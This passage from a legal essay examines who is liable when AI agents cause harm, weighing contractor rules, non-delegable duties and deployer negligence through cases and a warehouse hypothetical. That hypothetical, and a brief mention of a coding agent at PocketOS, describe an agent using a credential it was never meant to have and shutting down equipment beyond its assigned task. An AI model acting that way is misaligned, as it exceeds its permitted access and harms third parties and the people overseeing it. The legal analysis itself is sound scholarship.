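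Yao therefore uses the contractor test to protect the user while still giving the victim someone to sue. Without that extra step, treating software as a contractor would be the worst available rule for victims, because it would protect the deployer and leave victims with nobody to sue, since the contractor would be a program with no money. One reason for the original rule, that contractors could usually pay, would also no longer apply.

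Yao's approach may not help a business that deploys an agent. Heyneman was an individual using someone else's product, but the warehouse firm set the agent's permissions as well as its goal. The firm therefore helped build what Yao calls the agent's "capability space", and could be liable for doing that badly. The court would then ask whether the firm took reasonable precautions, which is an ordinary negligence question.

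Under the control test, a hirer's right to direct the work counts even if the hirer never uses it. A deployer can usually direct an agent closely, so by this test most agents look more like employees than contractors.

Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions. Yao also acknowledges that the company most likely to be liable often controls the logs, and proposes that courts hold missing or selective logs against whoever was in charge of keeping them. This sensible rule would be useful under any of the liability models.

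### The supplier as the contractor

A supplier, unlike its software, can own assets, buy insurance and appear in court. It also has control over the agent's design. If an agent misuses a credential, the deployer can revoke that credential, but it cannot usefully inspect the model or retrain it. Only the supplier or the developer can make the agent less likely to use other credentials it finds. A fix by either would protect every customer, whereas if deployers were liable, thousands of businesses might each pay to work around the same flaw.

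Businesses already rely on specialists in this way. A shop that hires a qualified electrician is not expected to check the wiring, and would probably do it badly. If the shop had to pay whenever the electrician was careless, it could try to recover the money, but it would be paying for a second dispute and might find that the electrician had gone out of business. It is simpler for the victim to sue the electrician. This is the best argument for the contractor model, and it is strongest when the harm comes from a hidden design flaw that no customer could have found.

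However, an electrician does the wiring, while a software supplier may only have provided a tool. A supplier that hosts and runs the agent and agrees to process the warehouse's orders does the work much as a contractor would. One that licenses software for the warehouse to configure and run is more like a company that rents out forklifts. The comparison fails altogether for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) concludes that the publisher of such a model has no agency relationship with the businesses that use it, and that liability therefore stays with the deployer.

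A supplier may also be unable to pay damages. In *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, Van Loo (2020) notes that businesses have an incentive to outsource to contractors with few assets. A large deployer could buy its riskiest agents from a start-up that cannot pay damages, which would leave victims in much the same position as if the software itself were the contractor.

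The contractor rule works best when one company decides how to do the job. Even a rich and competent supplier decides only part of this, because it shares control of the agent with the deployer.

### Suppliers that take over a function

The leading American case on suppliers of this kind is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 Mobley sued Workday, but none of the employers, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

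The federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a supplier can be such an agent if employers hand it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. It made no difference whether a person or a program rejected them. But if an employer used a spreadsheet program to filter out everyone over forty, the program's maker would not be an agent, because the program would have no part in deciding whom to hire.

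Lin was worried about a gap in liability. At the hearing, the court asked Workday about a supplier that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the supplier weren't liable either, apparently nobody would be.

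A supplier might answer that it is an independent contractor and not an agent, because its customers cannot see its decision rules or supervise them as they run. Chang replies that customers can still cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule individual decisions, and that a right of control counts even if nobody uses it. This is a good reason to call the supplier an agent, but it does not make the supplier an employee, because many courts require much more control for employment. A lawyer, for example, is usually both an agent of the client and an independent contractor. A supplier could therefore be liable as an agent without its customers being vicariously liable as its employers.

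The court's later rulings have kept Workday in the case but left a good deal of responsibility with its customers. In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley's age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants across the country. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that the claim covers only people whose applications went through Workday's AI features because an employer had turned them on. When an employer chose the screening criteria itself, the court treats the screening as the employer's own act.

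In June 2026 the court also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to continue. It held that this law makes Workday directly liable for its own part in hiring, regardless of its customers' liability, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood). In July the court refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling on the age claims, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page reports. It has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate. On 9 March 2027 it will hear the applicants' request to run the case as a full class action, which Workday opposes. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Workday has also asked the court to split the existing age action, which has about 15,000 members, into individual suits.

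Two disputes over evidence show how a supplier and its customers can each lack information that the other has. In May 2026 the court held that Workday's bias tests on one of its tools were privileged, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Strydom concludes that an employer cannot count on the supplier's tests to defend its own decisions. This supports the argument that deployers often can't inspect what they buy. But in July the court found that Workday's contracts prevented the company from freely accessing customers' password-protected accounts, which held the applicants' data. Such a supplier controls the design but may not know how its product affects particular people.

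*Mobley* is of limited help to a deployer. It depends on statutes that mention agents, so a neighbour with spoiled stock could not rely on it in an ordinary negligence claim. More importantly, the court made the supplier potentially liable without releasing its customers. Lin wrote that employers cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating a traditional function such as hiring. The contractor model would make the supplier liable instead of the deployer, whereas *Mobley* points towards making both liable.

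### The advantage of looking away

The most serious criticism of the contractor rule is that it can reward a hirer for not supervising. A business that directs the work closely may turn its contractor into an employee and become vicariously liable, and one that keeps control only over safety may acquire a duty to use that control carefully. A business that orders a result and does not supervise the work has a better chance of avoiding both.

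This problem is familiar from ride-hailing and delivery companies. Uber classifies its drivers as independent contractors. Amazon hires about 2,500 delivery companies, which employ 260,000 drivers. After an Uber driver killed six-year-old Sofia Liu on a San Francisco crossing, Uber told a court that it was a technology company and did not employ drivers.

Both companies still want enough control over their drivers to run a consistent service, but not so much that they become employers. According to Cunningham-Parmeter, Uber gives drivers fifteen seconds to respond to a trip request, sets fares and can remove drivers with poor ratings. Amazon decides the route, the order of deliveries, what drivers wear and which vans they use. It also tells its delivery companies to make 999 out of 1,000 deliveries on time.

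Courts have reached different conclusions about such arrangements. In *Young v. NEA Delivery* (2018), a cyclist in Santa Monica fell when the door of an Amazon delivery van opened into the bike lane. The driver worked for a separate company, but the court held that a jury could still find Amazon liable, partly because Amazon could order that company to dismiss its drivers. In *Hoffee v. AAC Transportation* (2019), a truck carrying Amazon deliveries hit a car head-on, and a court in Pennsylvania dismissed the claim against Amazon because Amazon had too little control over the driver.

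This approach can discourage useful precautions. Cunningham-Parmeter suggests that Amazon could remove dangerous left turns from its drivers' directions, as UPS has done. But the cyclist in *Young* pointed to Amazon's choice of route as evidence of control, and the next claimant could make the same argument about a safer route. A deployer could reasonably worry that adding approval steps and detailed logs to its AI agent would create similar evidence against it.

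Van Loo thinks courts already have the means to deal with this. The usual agency test has more than ten factors, which Van Loo argues obscure the important question of whether a company can monitor and punish the business it hired. Large companies can now watch their contractors remotely and threaten to cut them off from much of the market. Van Loo would treat surveillance tools and online platforms as stronger evidence for liability, and would also consider market share and company size.

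Cunningham-Parmeter would keep the control test but have judges apply it with its purpose in mind, by asking whether liability would compensate victims, deter accidents and place losses on the companies whose activities predictably cause them. Some older cases came close to this approach. In 1933, after one of its drivers hit a fruit vendor, a Washington taxi company argued that it owned no cabs and was not in the cab business. The court refused to dismiss the vendor's claim, warning that companies could otherwise run a fleet of a thousand cabs and take no responsibility for it. In the 1990s, Domino's Pizza argued that its franchises were independent contractors, but a Florida appeals court refused to accept this defence after looking at how closely the company's manual controlled them.

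The simplest answer for AI agents is to count the hirer's power to supervise, whether or not the hirer used it. A federal court in Rhode Island took this approach in *Narayanasamy v. Issa* (2020), where a passenger sued Uber after a crash. The court asked whether Uber had the power to control the driver, and left that question for a jury. Van Loo's proposal should work the same way. If installing a monitoring tool counted against a company but being able to install one did not, companies would still have a reason not to monitor. Almost every deployer can log its agent's actions and cut off the agent's access, so under this approach a deployer would gain nothing by leaving the logs off.

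A deployer might then choose an agent it cannot supervise. A court could treat that choice as negligent selection, at least if the job was risky and a more controllable agent was available at a reasonable price.

California courts have tried another solution for contractors' employees. In *Hooker v. Department of Transportation* (2002), the state's safety staff knew that a crane operator was pulling in the crane's stabilisers to let traffic pass, and the crane later tipped over and killed him. The California Supreme Court held that keeping control over safety made the state liable only if its use of that control had contributed to the accident. This rule removes the penalty for keeping a power to intervene, but it also protects a hirer who sees the danger and does nothing. It would be a poor rule for deployers of AI agents because it would protect a deployer that ignored an alert from its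 monitoring system.

If the power to supervise counts, the argument that software is a contractor largely fails, because deployers have so much power over their agents. The argument that suppliers are contractors is less affected. A small warehouse cannot monitor how a supplier trains or tests its product, and a supplier with thousands of customers would lose little if one left. On Van Loo's approach, that warehouse should not be liable for the supplier's design mistakes, but a retailer large enough to dictate the design might be.

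### The warehouse under each version

If the software is treated as the contractor, the warehouse firm is not vicariously liable, and the software has no money to pay damages. The neighbour therefore bears the $2 million loss unless one of the exceptions applies or somebody else was at fault.

Yao's framework would give the neighbour more options. The agent used a credential nobody meant it to use and affected a third party without asking for confirmation. If the log connects the shutdown to the backlog, liability depends on who should have imposed a limit. That could be the supplier if it offered no confirmation step, or the firm if it switched that step off. If the log does not connect them, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable, so the neighbour would not have to prove that anyone was careless.

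If the supplier is the contractor, the result depends on facts not given in the case. Suppose the supplier promised that its product would block this kind of login but carelessly failed to test the feature. The neighbour then has a good claim against the supplier, and the firm is not liable if it chose the product carefully and did its own part properly. If the firm's staff left the credential where the agent could find it, the firm is liable for that carelessness, because the contractor rule does not protect a hirer from liability for its own mistakes. If both companies took every sensible precaution, the neighbour's negligence claims against both fail, although the firm would probably have been liable under the employee model.

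The exceptions would not help the neighbour much. The firm would be liable for negligent selection if it had bought the agent without looking into a known history of misused credentials. It would be liable under the retained-control rule if a manager had approved the shutdown without asking what the unit cooled. Clearing orders is not unusually dangerous, though giving an agent control of refrigeration might call for special precautions. Apparent agency does not apply, because the neighbour never accepted a service.

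An injured employee of the firm would often be better off than the neighbour. The employee could receive workers' compensation and also sue the supplier for losses it doesn't cover. A supplier that insists it is an independent business would find it hard to claim an employer's protection from such a suit, but the employee would have to prove that the supplier was careless or its product defective.

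## Giving the deployer a duty it cannot delegate

The contractor rule does not protect a business that owes a non-delegable duty. The business can hire a contractor to do the work, but if the contractor is careless, the business has broken its own duty and has to pay damages. A deployer with such a duty would be liable for its supplier's careless design or testing, even if it had chosen the supplier carefully.

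### Whose breach it is

The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), also known as *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association*. In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson and suffered a serious brain injury. The council was responsible for her school but did not employ the swimming teacher or the lifeguard, who came from an outside business, Direct Swimming Services. Two lower courts rejected the argument that the council owed the girl a non-delegable duty. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the council had to ensure that whoever took the lesson did so carefully. It sent the case back for a judge to establish what had happened at the pool.

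Lady Hale, one of the judges, contrasted this with vicarious liability, where an employer is liable for its employee's breach. The council would be liable for breaching its own duty to the girl, even if it was not itself at fault, because its duty was to ensure that the people teaching her were not at fault.

This still does not guarantee the girl's safety. Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, relied on *Hughes v Percival* (1883), in which a builder working on one house cut into the wall it shared with the house next door. The owner who hired the builder had to ensure that the builder used reasonable skill and care, but not that the wall came to no harm. Likewise, the council would not be liable if the swimming teacher and lifeguard did everything properly and the girl still got into difficulties.

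### The English categories

English law recognises two broad groups of non-delegable duties. One covers hazardous work, such as digging up a public road. Sumption called this group "anomalous" and thought that courts might need to reconsider the line between ordinary and extraordinary hazards. The other depends on the relationship between the defendant and the injured person. In *Woodland*, Sumption listed five features of these cases:

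1. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant for protection, such as a prisoner or a care home resident.
2. The claimant was already in the defendant's care before anything went wrong, in circumstances that imply a positive duty to protect them.
3. The claimant has no say in whether the defendant does the work itself or gives it to someone else.
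4. The defendant has delegated a function that is an integral part of its duty, along with the care or control of the claimant that goes with it.
5. The third party was careless in performing that function, and not in some incidental matter.

The fourth feature excludes a defendant who undertook only to arrange a service. An education authority that had to arrange and pay for children's transport was not liable when the taxi firm it used was careless. The Ministry of Defence was not liable for a hospital it had engaged to treat soldiers' families, because it had not undertaken to provide the treatment itself.

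One of the oldest of these duties is an employer's duty to provide staff with a safe workplace, safe equipment and a safe system of working. In *McDermid v Nash Dredging* (1987), the House of Lords held that an employer who delegates the performance of this duty cannot escape liability by showing that it reasonably believed the delegate was competent.

### The driver with the faulty brakes

American courts have also used non-delegable duties to protect strangers. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a Supreme Court of California case, Ramona Rath's brakes failed and her car hit Kathleen Maloney's, which was waiting at a traffic light. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes about three months earlier and fitted a hose badly, so it rubbed against a wheel until it burst. Rath had no warning, and only a mechanic would have noticed the fault.

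The court refused to make drivers strictly liable for brake failures. Chief Justice Traynor thought this would require a new set of rules for accidents with several causes, and that writing them was a job for the legislature. But the court held that Rath could not delegate her statutory duty to take reasonable care of her brakes, so she was liable for the mechanic's carelessness. Traynor reasoned that the owner benefits most from the car, chooses the mechanic, can insist on one who is able to pay, and can demand an indemnity. He also thought insurance should count as a cost of the owner's activity. Most of these reasons apply equally to a business that buys an AI agent, though a small firm buying on a large supplier's standard terms may not be able to demand much.

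Traynor drew on categories in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. The last column below suggests where an agent from an outside supplier might fit.

| Section | Who owes the duty | Possible AI example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 416 | Someone who hires a contractor for work that is dangerous without special precautions | An agent operating a crane over a street |
| 422 | A landowner, who must keep the property reasonably safe | An agent controlling the lifts in a shopping centre |
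| 423 | Someone whose activity could kill or seriously injure people unless its equipment is carefully maintained | An agent deciding when delivery vans need new brakes |
| 424 | Someone whom a statute or regulation requires to provide specified safeguards | An agent running a legally required gas alarm |
| 428 | A business that operates under a public franchise | An agent dispatching a city's buses |

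These categories depend mostly on danger or on specific legal obligations, so the victim need not have been in the defendant's care. But they would leave out most of the office work that businesses now give to agents.

### Recent Australian decisions

Australia's highest court, the High Court, widened these duties in February 2026 in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church*. A priest had sexually assaulted a 13-year-old boy in 1969. The diocese could not be vicariously liable, because a 2024 decision had confined vicarious liability to employers and the priest was not an employee. A majority of the High Court nevertheless held that the diocese had breached a non-delegable duty to the boy. The court also overturned an earlier ruling that an intentional crime could never breach such a duty.

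Under the test the court adopted, the defendant must have taken on the care, supervision or control of another person or their property, or be in a position where it assumes a particular responsibility for their safety. The property can be goods or land, according to Justice Edelman's judgment, which Law and Religion Australia's *Strict liability for abuse committed by non-employees* (2026) quotes. The test is wider than Sumption's list, which mainly covers vulnerable people.

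A New South Wales judge soon applied *AA* to an injured employee's claim in *Ward v Endeavour Coal* (2026), which Carter Newell's *Whose Worker Is It Anyway?* describes. Jason Ward was riding in a vehicle through a mine when the driver, who came from a labour hire company, passed too close to stored equipment and crushed Ward's arm. The judge held that Ward's employer had to ensure that the driver took reasonable care, and that choosing and supervising the driver carefully was not enough. Several earlier Australian decisions had required some fault by the employer itself.

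*Ward* could matter a good deal to deployers because the accident came from one person's misjudgment. In *Wilsons & Clyde Coal v English* (1938), the House of Lords had said that an employer's personal duty did not cover a worker's casual slip. If courts followed *Ward*, a single careless act by a supplier's engineer might make the deployer liable to its own staff.

### An NHS Trust and its diagnostic tool

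The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which ruled out vicarious liability for an AI's own conduct, added a discussion of non-delegable duties to its final statement in July 2026. The consultation draft had not mentioned them, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. In the taskforce's main example, an NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals in England, buys an AI diagnostic tool from a company and uses it on patients, and a defect in the tool harms one of them.

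The taskforce concluded that the Trust cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect was the developer's fault because, as Mandagere explains, diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare the Trust has taken responsibility for providing. This matches the fourth feature in *Woodland*. So the Trust is liable to the patient for the developer's carelessness even if it chose the tool carefully and its staff used it properly. The Trust can then seek a contribution from the developer.

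The taskforce also mentioned roadworks that endanger road users, and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. It did not suggest that every business owes such a duty to everyone its AI might harm.

### Why it suits AI agents

A non-delegable duty avoids the main legal difficulty with treating an AI agent as an employee. The hospital or employer owes the duty, so a court does not need to find that the software owed one. If the supplier's engineers were careless, the wrong is an ordinary human one, and the court can hold the deployer liable without deciding whether software can commit a wrong.

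The claimant does not need to prove that the deployer controlled the supplier either. Sumption wrote that the holder of such a duty is liable "in spite of the fact that he may have" no control over the surroundings in which the injury happens. In the relationships he was describing, the relevant control is over the claimant. A deployer would therefore gain nothing by avoiding supervision of its supplier. Under the contractor rule it could, which is a serious weakness of that rule.

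The duty also deals well with outsourcing. Lady Hale imagined three girls injured by careless swimming teachers. One attends a private school, one a state school that employs its own swimming teachers, and one a state school that uses a contractor. The first girl's parents have a contract with the school and the second girl can rely on vicarious liability, but without a non-delegable duty the third could not sue her school. Lady Hale thought an ordinary person would find this baffling. A patient whose scan was misread could reasonably feel the same on learning that a claim against the hospital depended on whether it had used its own radiologist, an agency or a software company.

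The legal scholar Glanville Williams objected in 1956 that victims hardly need a non-delegable duty, because contractors can usually pay. In *Woodland*, Lady Hale replied that large organisations now outsource work to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. But a clinic that uses a model from one of the largest technology companies is closer to the situation Williams had in mind.

A business could still reduce its liability by promising less. A clinic that diagnoses patients with an AI tool has undertaken to diagnose them. If it only gives them a link to another company's symptom checker, it may have merely arranged for advice, like the education authority that arranged the taxis. Courts would have to look at what patients reasonably understood the clinic to be offering, because otherwise a few lines in the terms of service might remove the duty.

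### When nobody was careless

Suppose the Trust's tool misses a tumour that most radiologists would have seen. The developer tested the tool thoroughly, the Trust checked it and trained its staff, and the radiologist had good reason to rely on it. Lawyers could disagree about whether the Trust has broken its duty.

The usual account of these duties suggests that it has not. The Trust had to ensure that people took reasonable care, and they did. In *AA*, three High Court judges held in a joint judgment that the holder of a non-delegable duty is liable only if it or its delegate failed to take reasonable care. The fifth feature in *Woodland* likewise requires a careless third party. The taskforce's example doesn't settle the point, because it concerns a defect that is the developer's fault.

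The patient could then end up with no remedy. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) expects defendants to argue that a clinician who reasonably relied on a wrong output was not negligent. Claimants would have to consider suing the developer or supplier instead. But Mandagere reports the taskforce's view that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict. Product liability may not help either, because the British statute does not clearly cover software that is not part of a physical product.

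The patient's best reply is that the Trust promised a careful reading of the scan and did not provide one. If a human radiologist had missed an obvious tumour, nobody would excuse the Trust because the radiologist had trained at a good hospital. *Woodland* offers some support, because Lord Sumption quoted Lord Browne-Wilkinson's view that a hospital could be liable for a staff member's negligent act even if that person owed the patient no duty of their own. On this view, it should not matter that software owes no duties, and a court could compare its reading with a competent radiologist's.

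But Browne-Wilkinson was discussing human staff, who can be careless whether or not they owe a duty. A court that applied the same reasoning to software would have to treat the tool itself as careless, which is what makes the employee model difficult. As the law stands, English and Australian courts would probably reject the patient's claim. The non-delegable duty therefore avoids the problem of personhood when a human somewhere in the supply chain was careless, but not when the software failed and no one was careless.

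It will often be unclear which of these happened. In *Clark v. Dziabas* (1968), which the Supreme Court of California decided on the same day as *Maloney*, a driver's brakes had also failed. Someone had repaired a brake line with what an expert called "very amateurish" soldering, but there was no evidence of who had done it or when. The court held that the driver had to prove that neither he nor anyone he had employed to repair or inspect the brakes had been careless. He had not proved this, but the court gave him another chance.

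This would be a good rule for AI agents. A patient can rarely find out how a company tested its model, whereas a hospital can at least ask for the test results before it buys. If the hospital could not show that everyone had taken care, it would pay damages. The rule would be hard on a deployer whose supplier refused to disclose anything, but the deployer is better placed than the patient to insist on disclosure in advance.

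In *Clark*, the driver was responsible for the carelessness of his own mechanics but not for that of a previous owner. He could escape liability by proving that the bad soldering was already there when he bought the car and that no reasonable inspection afterwards would have revealed it. A business that buys a finished agent might likewise argue that a hidden flaw came with the product and that the developer was never its delegate.

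The NHS Trust could not rely on this argument, because the tool performs part of the diagnosis that the Trust undertook to provide. Other deployers might have more success. Lander & Rogers' *Non-delegable duty expanded* quotes the joint judgment in *AA*, which defines a delegate as a person performing a function for the duty-holder. A supplier that runs an agent for a hospital every day fits this definition well, but a developer that released a model a year earlier and has never heard of the hospital fits it much less well, even though the developer's mistake may have caused the harm.

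### Three victims of one shutdown

In the warehouse case, the injured employee has the strongest claim. The firm owes its staff a safe system of work, which includes how software controls the equipment around them. If the supplier had carelessly failed to test its block on administrator logins, the firm would be liable to the employee even if it had been careful itself. The duty would make little difference where workers' compensation replaces such claims.

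The neighbour was never in the firm's care, so most of the features in *Woodland* are missing. The neighbour's best authority is *Hughes v Percival*, because the two businesses share a refrigeration unit much as the two houses shared a wall. However, the owner in *Hughes* had ordered building work that involved the wall and exposed it to an obvious risk. The warehouse firm only asked for a backlog of orders to be cleared, and nobody meant the agent to touch the refrigeration. The neighbour's argument would be much stronger if the agent's job had been to manage the unit.

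An Australian neighbour could also cite *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), in which a fire spread from the defendant's premises and damaged goods stored next door. The High Court found a non-delegable duty because the person in control of the premises had allowed a dangerous activity there, and those outside could do nothing about it. The neighbour was just as helpless, but processing orders is not dangerous in the same way. A Californian neighbour would face a similar difficulty with *Maloney*, which concerned a threat to life.

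Now suppose the shutdown also spoils food that a customer had paid the firm to keep cold. A business that takes paid custody of someone's goods must see that anyone it entrusts them to takes proper care of them. The customer could recover from the firm on this basis for the supplier's carelessness, but the neighbour could not, even for identical goods lost in the same shutdown.

The reason for the difference is that the customer and the employee relied on the firm to look after them or their property. Yet the neighbour had even less choice about the agent than they did. In *Woodland*, Sumption wanted to stop the exception "from eating up the rule", and he held that the degree of risk alone could not create a non-delegable duty. A judge who wanted to help the neighbour would have to explain why other strangers injured by careless contractors should not get the same help, which is a good reason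 to leave any general duty for deployers to the legislature.

### Writing a general duty

The law could impose a general duty on every deployer to ensure that those who build, supply or run its agent take reasonable care not to harm anyone the agent's work might foreseeably affect. This duty would protect the neighbour if the supplier had been careless. It would also make deployers liable for mistakes by companies they have no dealings with.

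New South Wales has tried something similar for defective buildings. *Statutory duties of care for construction work* (Bell, 2025) describes a 2020 Act that requires people who carry out construction work to take reasonable care to avoid economic loss from defects, and forbids them to delegate the duty. In *Pafburn v The Owners* (2024), a developer and a builder tried to limit their liability by having the court assign part of the blame to the subcontractors who had done the work. The High Court of Australia refused, four to three. Owners can therefore recover the whole loss from a developer or builder that has broken the duty, and that developer or builder must bring its own claims to recover anything from the subcontractors.

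The neighbouring state of Victoria has no equivalent duty. After a fire exposed combustible cladding on a Melbourne apartment building, the builder transferred 97% of its liability to consultants. Rules like Victoria's are fairer to a builder that chose its specialists well, but the owners are not fully compensated if one of the specialists cannot pay. The dissenting judges in *Pafburn* thought it odd that a builder might be liable for a specialist it had "reasonably chosen". A small warehouse could raise the same objection to being liable for a developer whose model it cannot inspect.

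A legislature that wanted a duty of this kind for AI agents should state clearly whether deployers can reduce their liability by blaming others, since in New South Wales the judges settled that question by a single vote. It would also have to decide which losses the duty covers. The New South Wales Act covers economic loss because the courts had been reluctant to allow such claims in ordinary negligence. Without similar wording, a deployer might have to pay for spoiled stock but not for a day's cancelled bookings.

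The hardest decision would be what to do when nobody was careless. The legislature could leave the loss with the victim, or judge the agent as if it were a person doing the same job, which would amount to adopting the employee model. A sensible compromise would be to follow *Clark* and make the deployer pay unless it proves that everyone responsible for the agent took reasonable care. The statute would then have to list the responsible parties. Including the developer of the underlying model would protect victims much better, but a deployer might find it almost impossible to prove that a company it has never dealt with was careful.

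A more modest law could require particular safeguards and make deployers liable if their suppliers failed to provide them. Similarly, in *Maloney*, the California Vehicle Code required working brakes, and the court decided that the duty to maintain them was non-delegable. A regulation might require a person's approval before an agent shuts down equipment that another business depends on. If the supplier had carelessly left out the approval step, the neighbour could recover from the warehouse firm without arguing over how careful an agent ought to be. But legislators would have to anticipate each danger, and in the warehouse case the agent may have found a route that nobody expected.

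## Holding the deployer liable for its own conduct

The neighbour could also sue the warehouse firm for its own conduct. The firm chose the agent, set its permissions and decided how closely to watch it. If it did any of this carelessly and the stock spoiled as a result, it is directly liable in negligence. The court does not have to decide whether software is like an employee or whether its supplier is like a plumber. Some lawyers think this ordinary claim is enough, perhaps with a few adjustments.

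### Is AI a special case?

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that legal writers often exaggerate how unpredictable AI is, and that few technologies are new enough to need new law. Many scholars think nobody can predict what an AI agent will do or fully explain its actions afterwards, and conclude that negligence law is inadequate for AI agents. Herbosch attributes this conclusion to "technological exceptionalism", the belief that a sufficiently new technology must need new law.

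Negligence law requires a defendant to foresee only the general category of harm, not the exact accident, and any business that uses an AI agent knows that the agent will sometimes make mistakes. Courts can therefore decide whether relying on the agent was a reasonable risk, as they have long done with other risks. They also have experience with uncertain causes. When a patient dies after careless treatment, it is often unclear whether proper treatment would have saved them. Courts decide which is more likely, and some award damages for the lost chance of recovery. Herbosch would like courts to use similar methods for AI, but concedes that they have mostly limited the more generous ones to medical cases, so other victims may struggle to get compensation.

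This argument works best for agents with narrow jobs. A tool that reads scans can misread them, and a self-driving car can hit someone, so the possible harms are easy to list. Herbosch accepts that the position could change as agents become more autonomous. General-purpose agents are already on sale, and even a coding agent can go well beyond its job, as PocketOS found. A business can foresee that such an agent might do some damage, but the more the agent can do, the less this helps the business choose precautions.

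Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), thinks this versatility is a reason to rely on negligence. The models behind today's agents can do so many things that no specialised rule will fit them all, and negligence is the most general rule in tort law. Ramakrishnan is writing about developers, but the main objection to vicarious liability applies to deployers too. The test should be whether the company behaved reasonably, since asking whether its software did can give strange answers.

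Suppose a user tells a company's chatbot things that suggest she is suicidal. A week later she asks another of the company's chatbots which tall buildings are nearby, and it tells her. If the company were liable only for its chatbots' carelessness, it would have a better defence than if she had gone back to the first chatbot, because the second had no warning. Yet the company could have passed the warning on. Something similar could happen at the warehouse if a maintenance agent learned that the refrigeration unit also served the business next door, and the agent clearing orders then shut the unit off. Perhaps neither agent was careless, but the firm may well have been, for failing to get the first agent's information to the second.

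Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could judge software by comparing its error rate with that of human professionals. If nearly all doctors use the same diagnostic model, courts would largely be comparing the model with itself.

These are good reasons to keep direct liability but weaker reasons to reject vicarious liability, since a court could impose both. Ramakrishnan replies that adding vicarious liability could distort a company's choice of precautions. A developer might train its model to refuse suspicious requests even when checking users' identities would work better, because only the refusals would make the model's behavior look careful.

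### What a careful deployer would do

The neighbour first has to show that the firm owed it a duty of care. Herbosch points out that no single duty covers every deployer. Doctors and drivers who use agents, for example, owe the duties that come with those roles to their patients and to other road users. But American law also imposes a general duty of reasonable care on anyone whose conduct risks physically harming others, and using AI does not raise the standard. English and Singaporean courts pay more attention to how close the two sides were. Here the firm and its neighbour share a refrigeration unit, so the firm clearly should have had the neighbour in mind.

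Showing that the firm fell short of reasonable care is harder. Herbosch divides a deployer's care into choosing an agent that suits the job and supervising it properly. Supervision can mean reading everything the agent produces, checking only the notable results, or periodically reviewing its general performance. If nobody can usefully supervise the agent, perhaps because it works too fast, a court should look more closely at the decision to use it and to keep using it after signs of trouble.

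American judges often weigh precautions with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < PL

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent as first set up has a 1% chance each year of shutting off the shared unit and destroying $2 million of stock. The expected loss is then $20,000 a year.

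| Precaution | Yearly cost (B) | Yearly chance of a shutdown | Expected loss avoided (PL) | Negligent to leave out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the administrator credential out of the agent's reach | $2,000 | Falls from 1% to 0.2% | $16,000 | Yes |
| Require a manager's approval for equipment shutdowns, with the credential still in reach | $4,000 | Falls from 1% to 0.1% | $18,000 | Yes |
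| Require the same approval once the credential is out of reach | $4,000 | Falls from 0.2% to 0.02% | $3,600 | No |
| Have a person approve every step the agent takes | $90,000 | Falls from 1% to 0% | $20,000 | No |

A firm that has taken one sensible precaution may therefore not need another, while a firm that has taken neither risks liability whichever omission the neighbour relies on. The result in the third row is close, and a court might well decide it the other way. An approval step would also protect the firm's own staff and other equipment, and the court should count every loss that the precaution could foreseeably prevent. In a real case nobody would know the probabilities this precisely, especially for a new agent, so the formula is more useful for organising an argument than for settling it.

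The formula also limits what a deployer has to do. A firm that secured the credential but did not add the approval step would leave a 0.2% chance of a shutdown each year, an expected annual loss of $4,000. If the shutdown happened, the neighbour would bear the whole $2 million. Under the employee model, the firm would pay instead if a careful worker would have left the unit running.

Herbosch is not entirely consistent about whether this is acceptable. Herbosch argues that developers and deployers need strict liability when the victim never chose to deal with an AI agent, such as a cyclist hit by a self-driving car, because these victims can do nothing to protect themselves. But in the overall framework, Herbosch rejects strict liability for deployers as too inflexible and proposes that a deployer's duty become more demanding the better it understands its agent, coming close to strict liability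 in simple cases. Herbosch also wants developers to be strictly liable for most harm, which would give the victim someone else to sue when the deployer had been careful. American law does not generally impose that strict liability on developers. Courts would probably treat an agent's errors as a design defect, and the victim would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Without a strictly liable developer to sue, the case for excusing a careful deployer is much weaker.

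### Guidance as a yardstick

Official guidance, such as the Australian Signals Directorate's advice on least privilege and approval, can give a court something more concrete than a formula. IMDA's working group in Singapore discussed graduated oversight, in which software monitors routine, low-risk tasks and flags exceptions, while a person authorises significant decisions. The group listed overly broad permissions and a lack of approval thresholds among the mistakes a company running agents might make.

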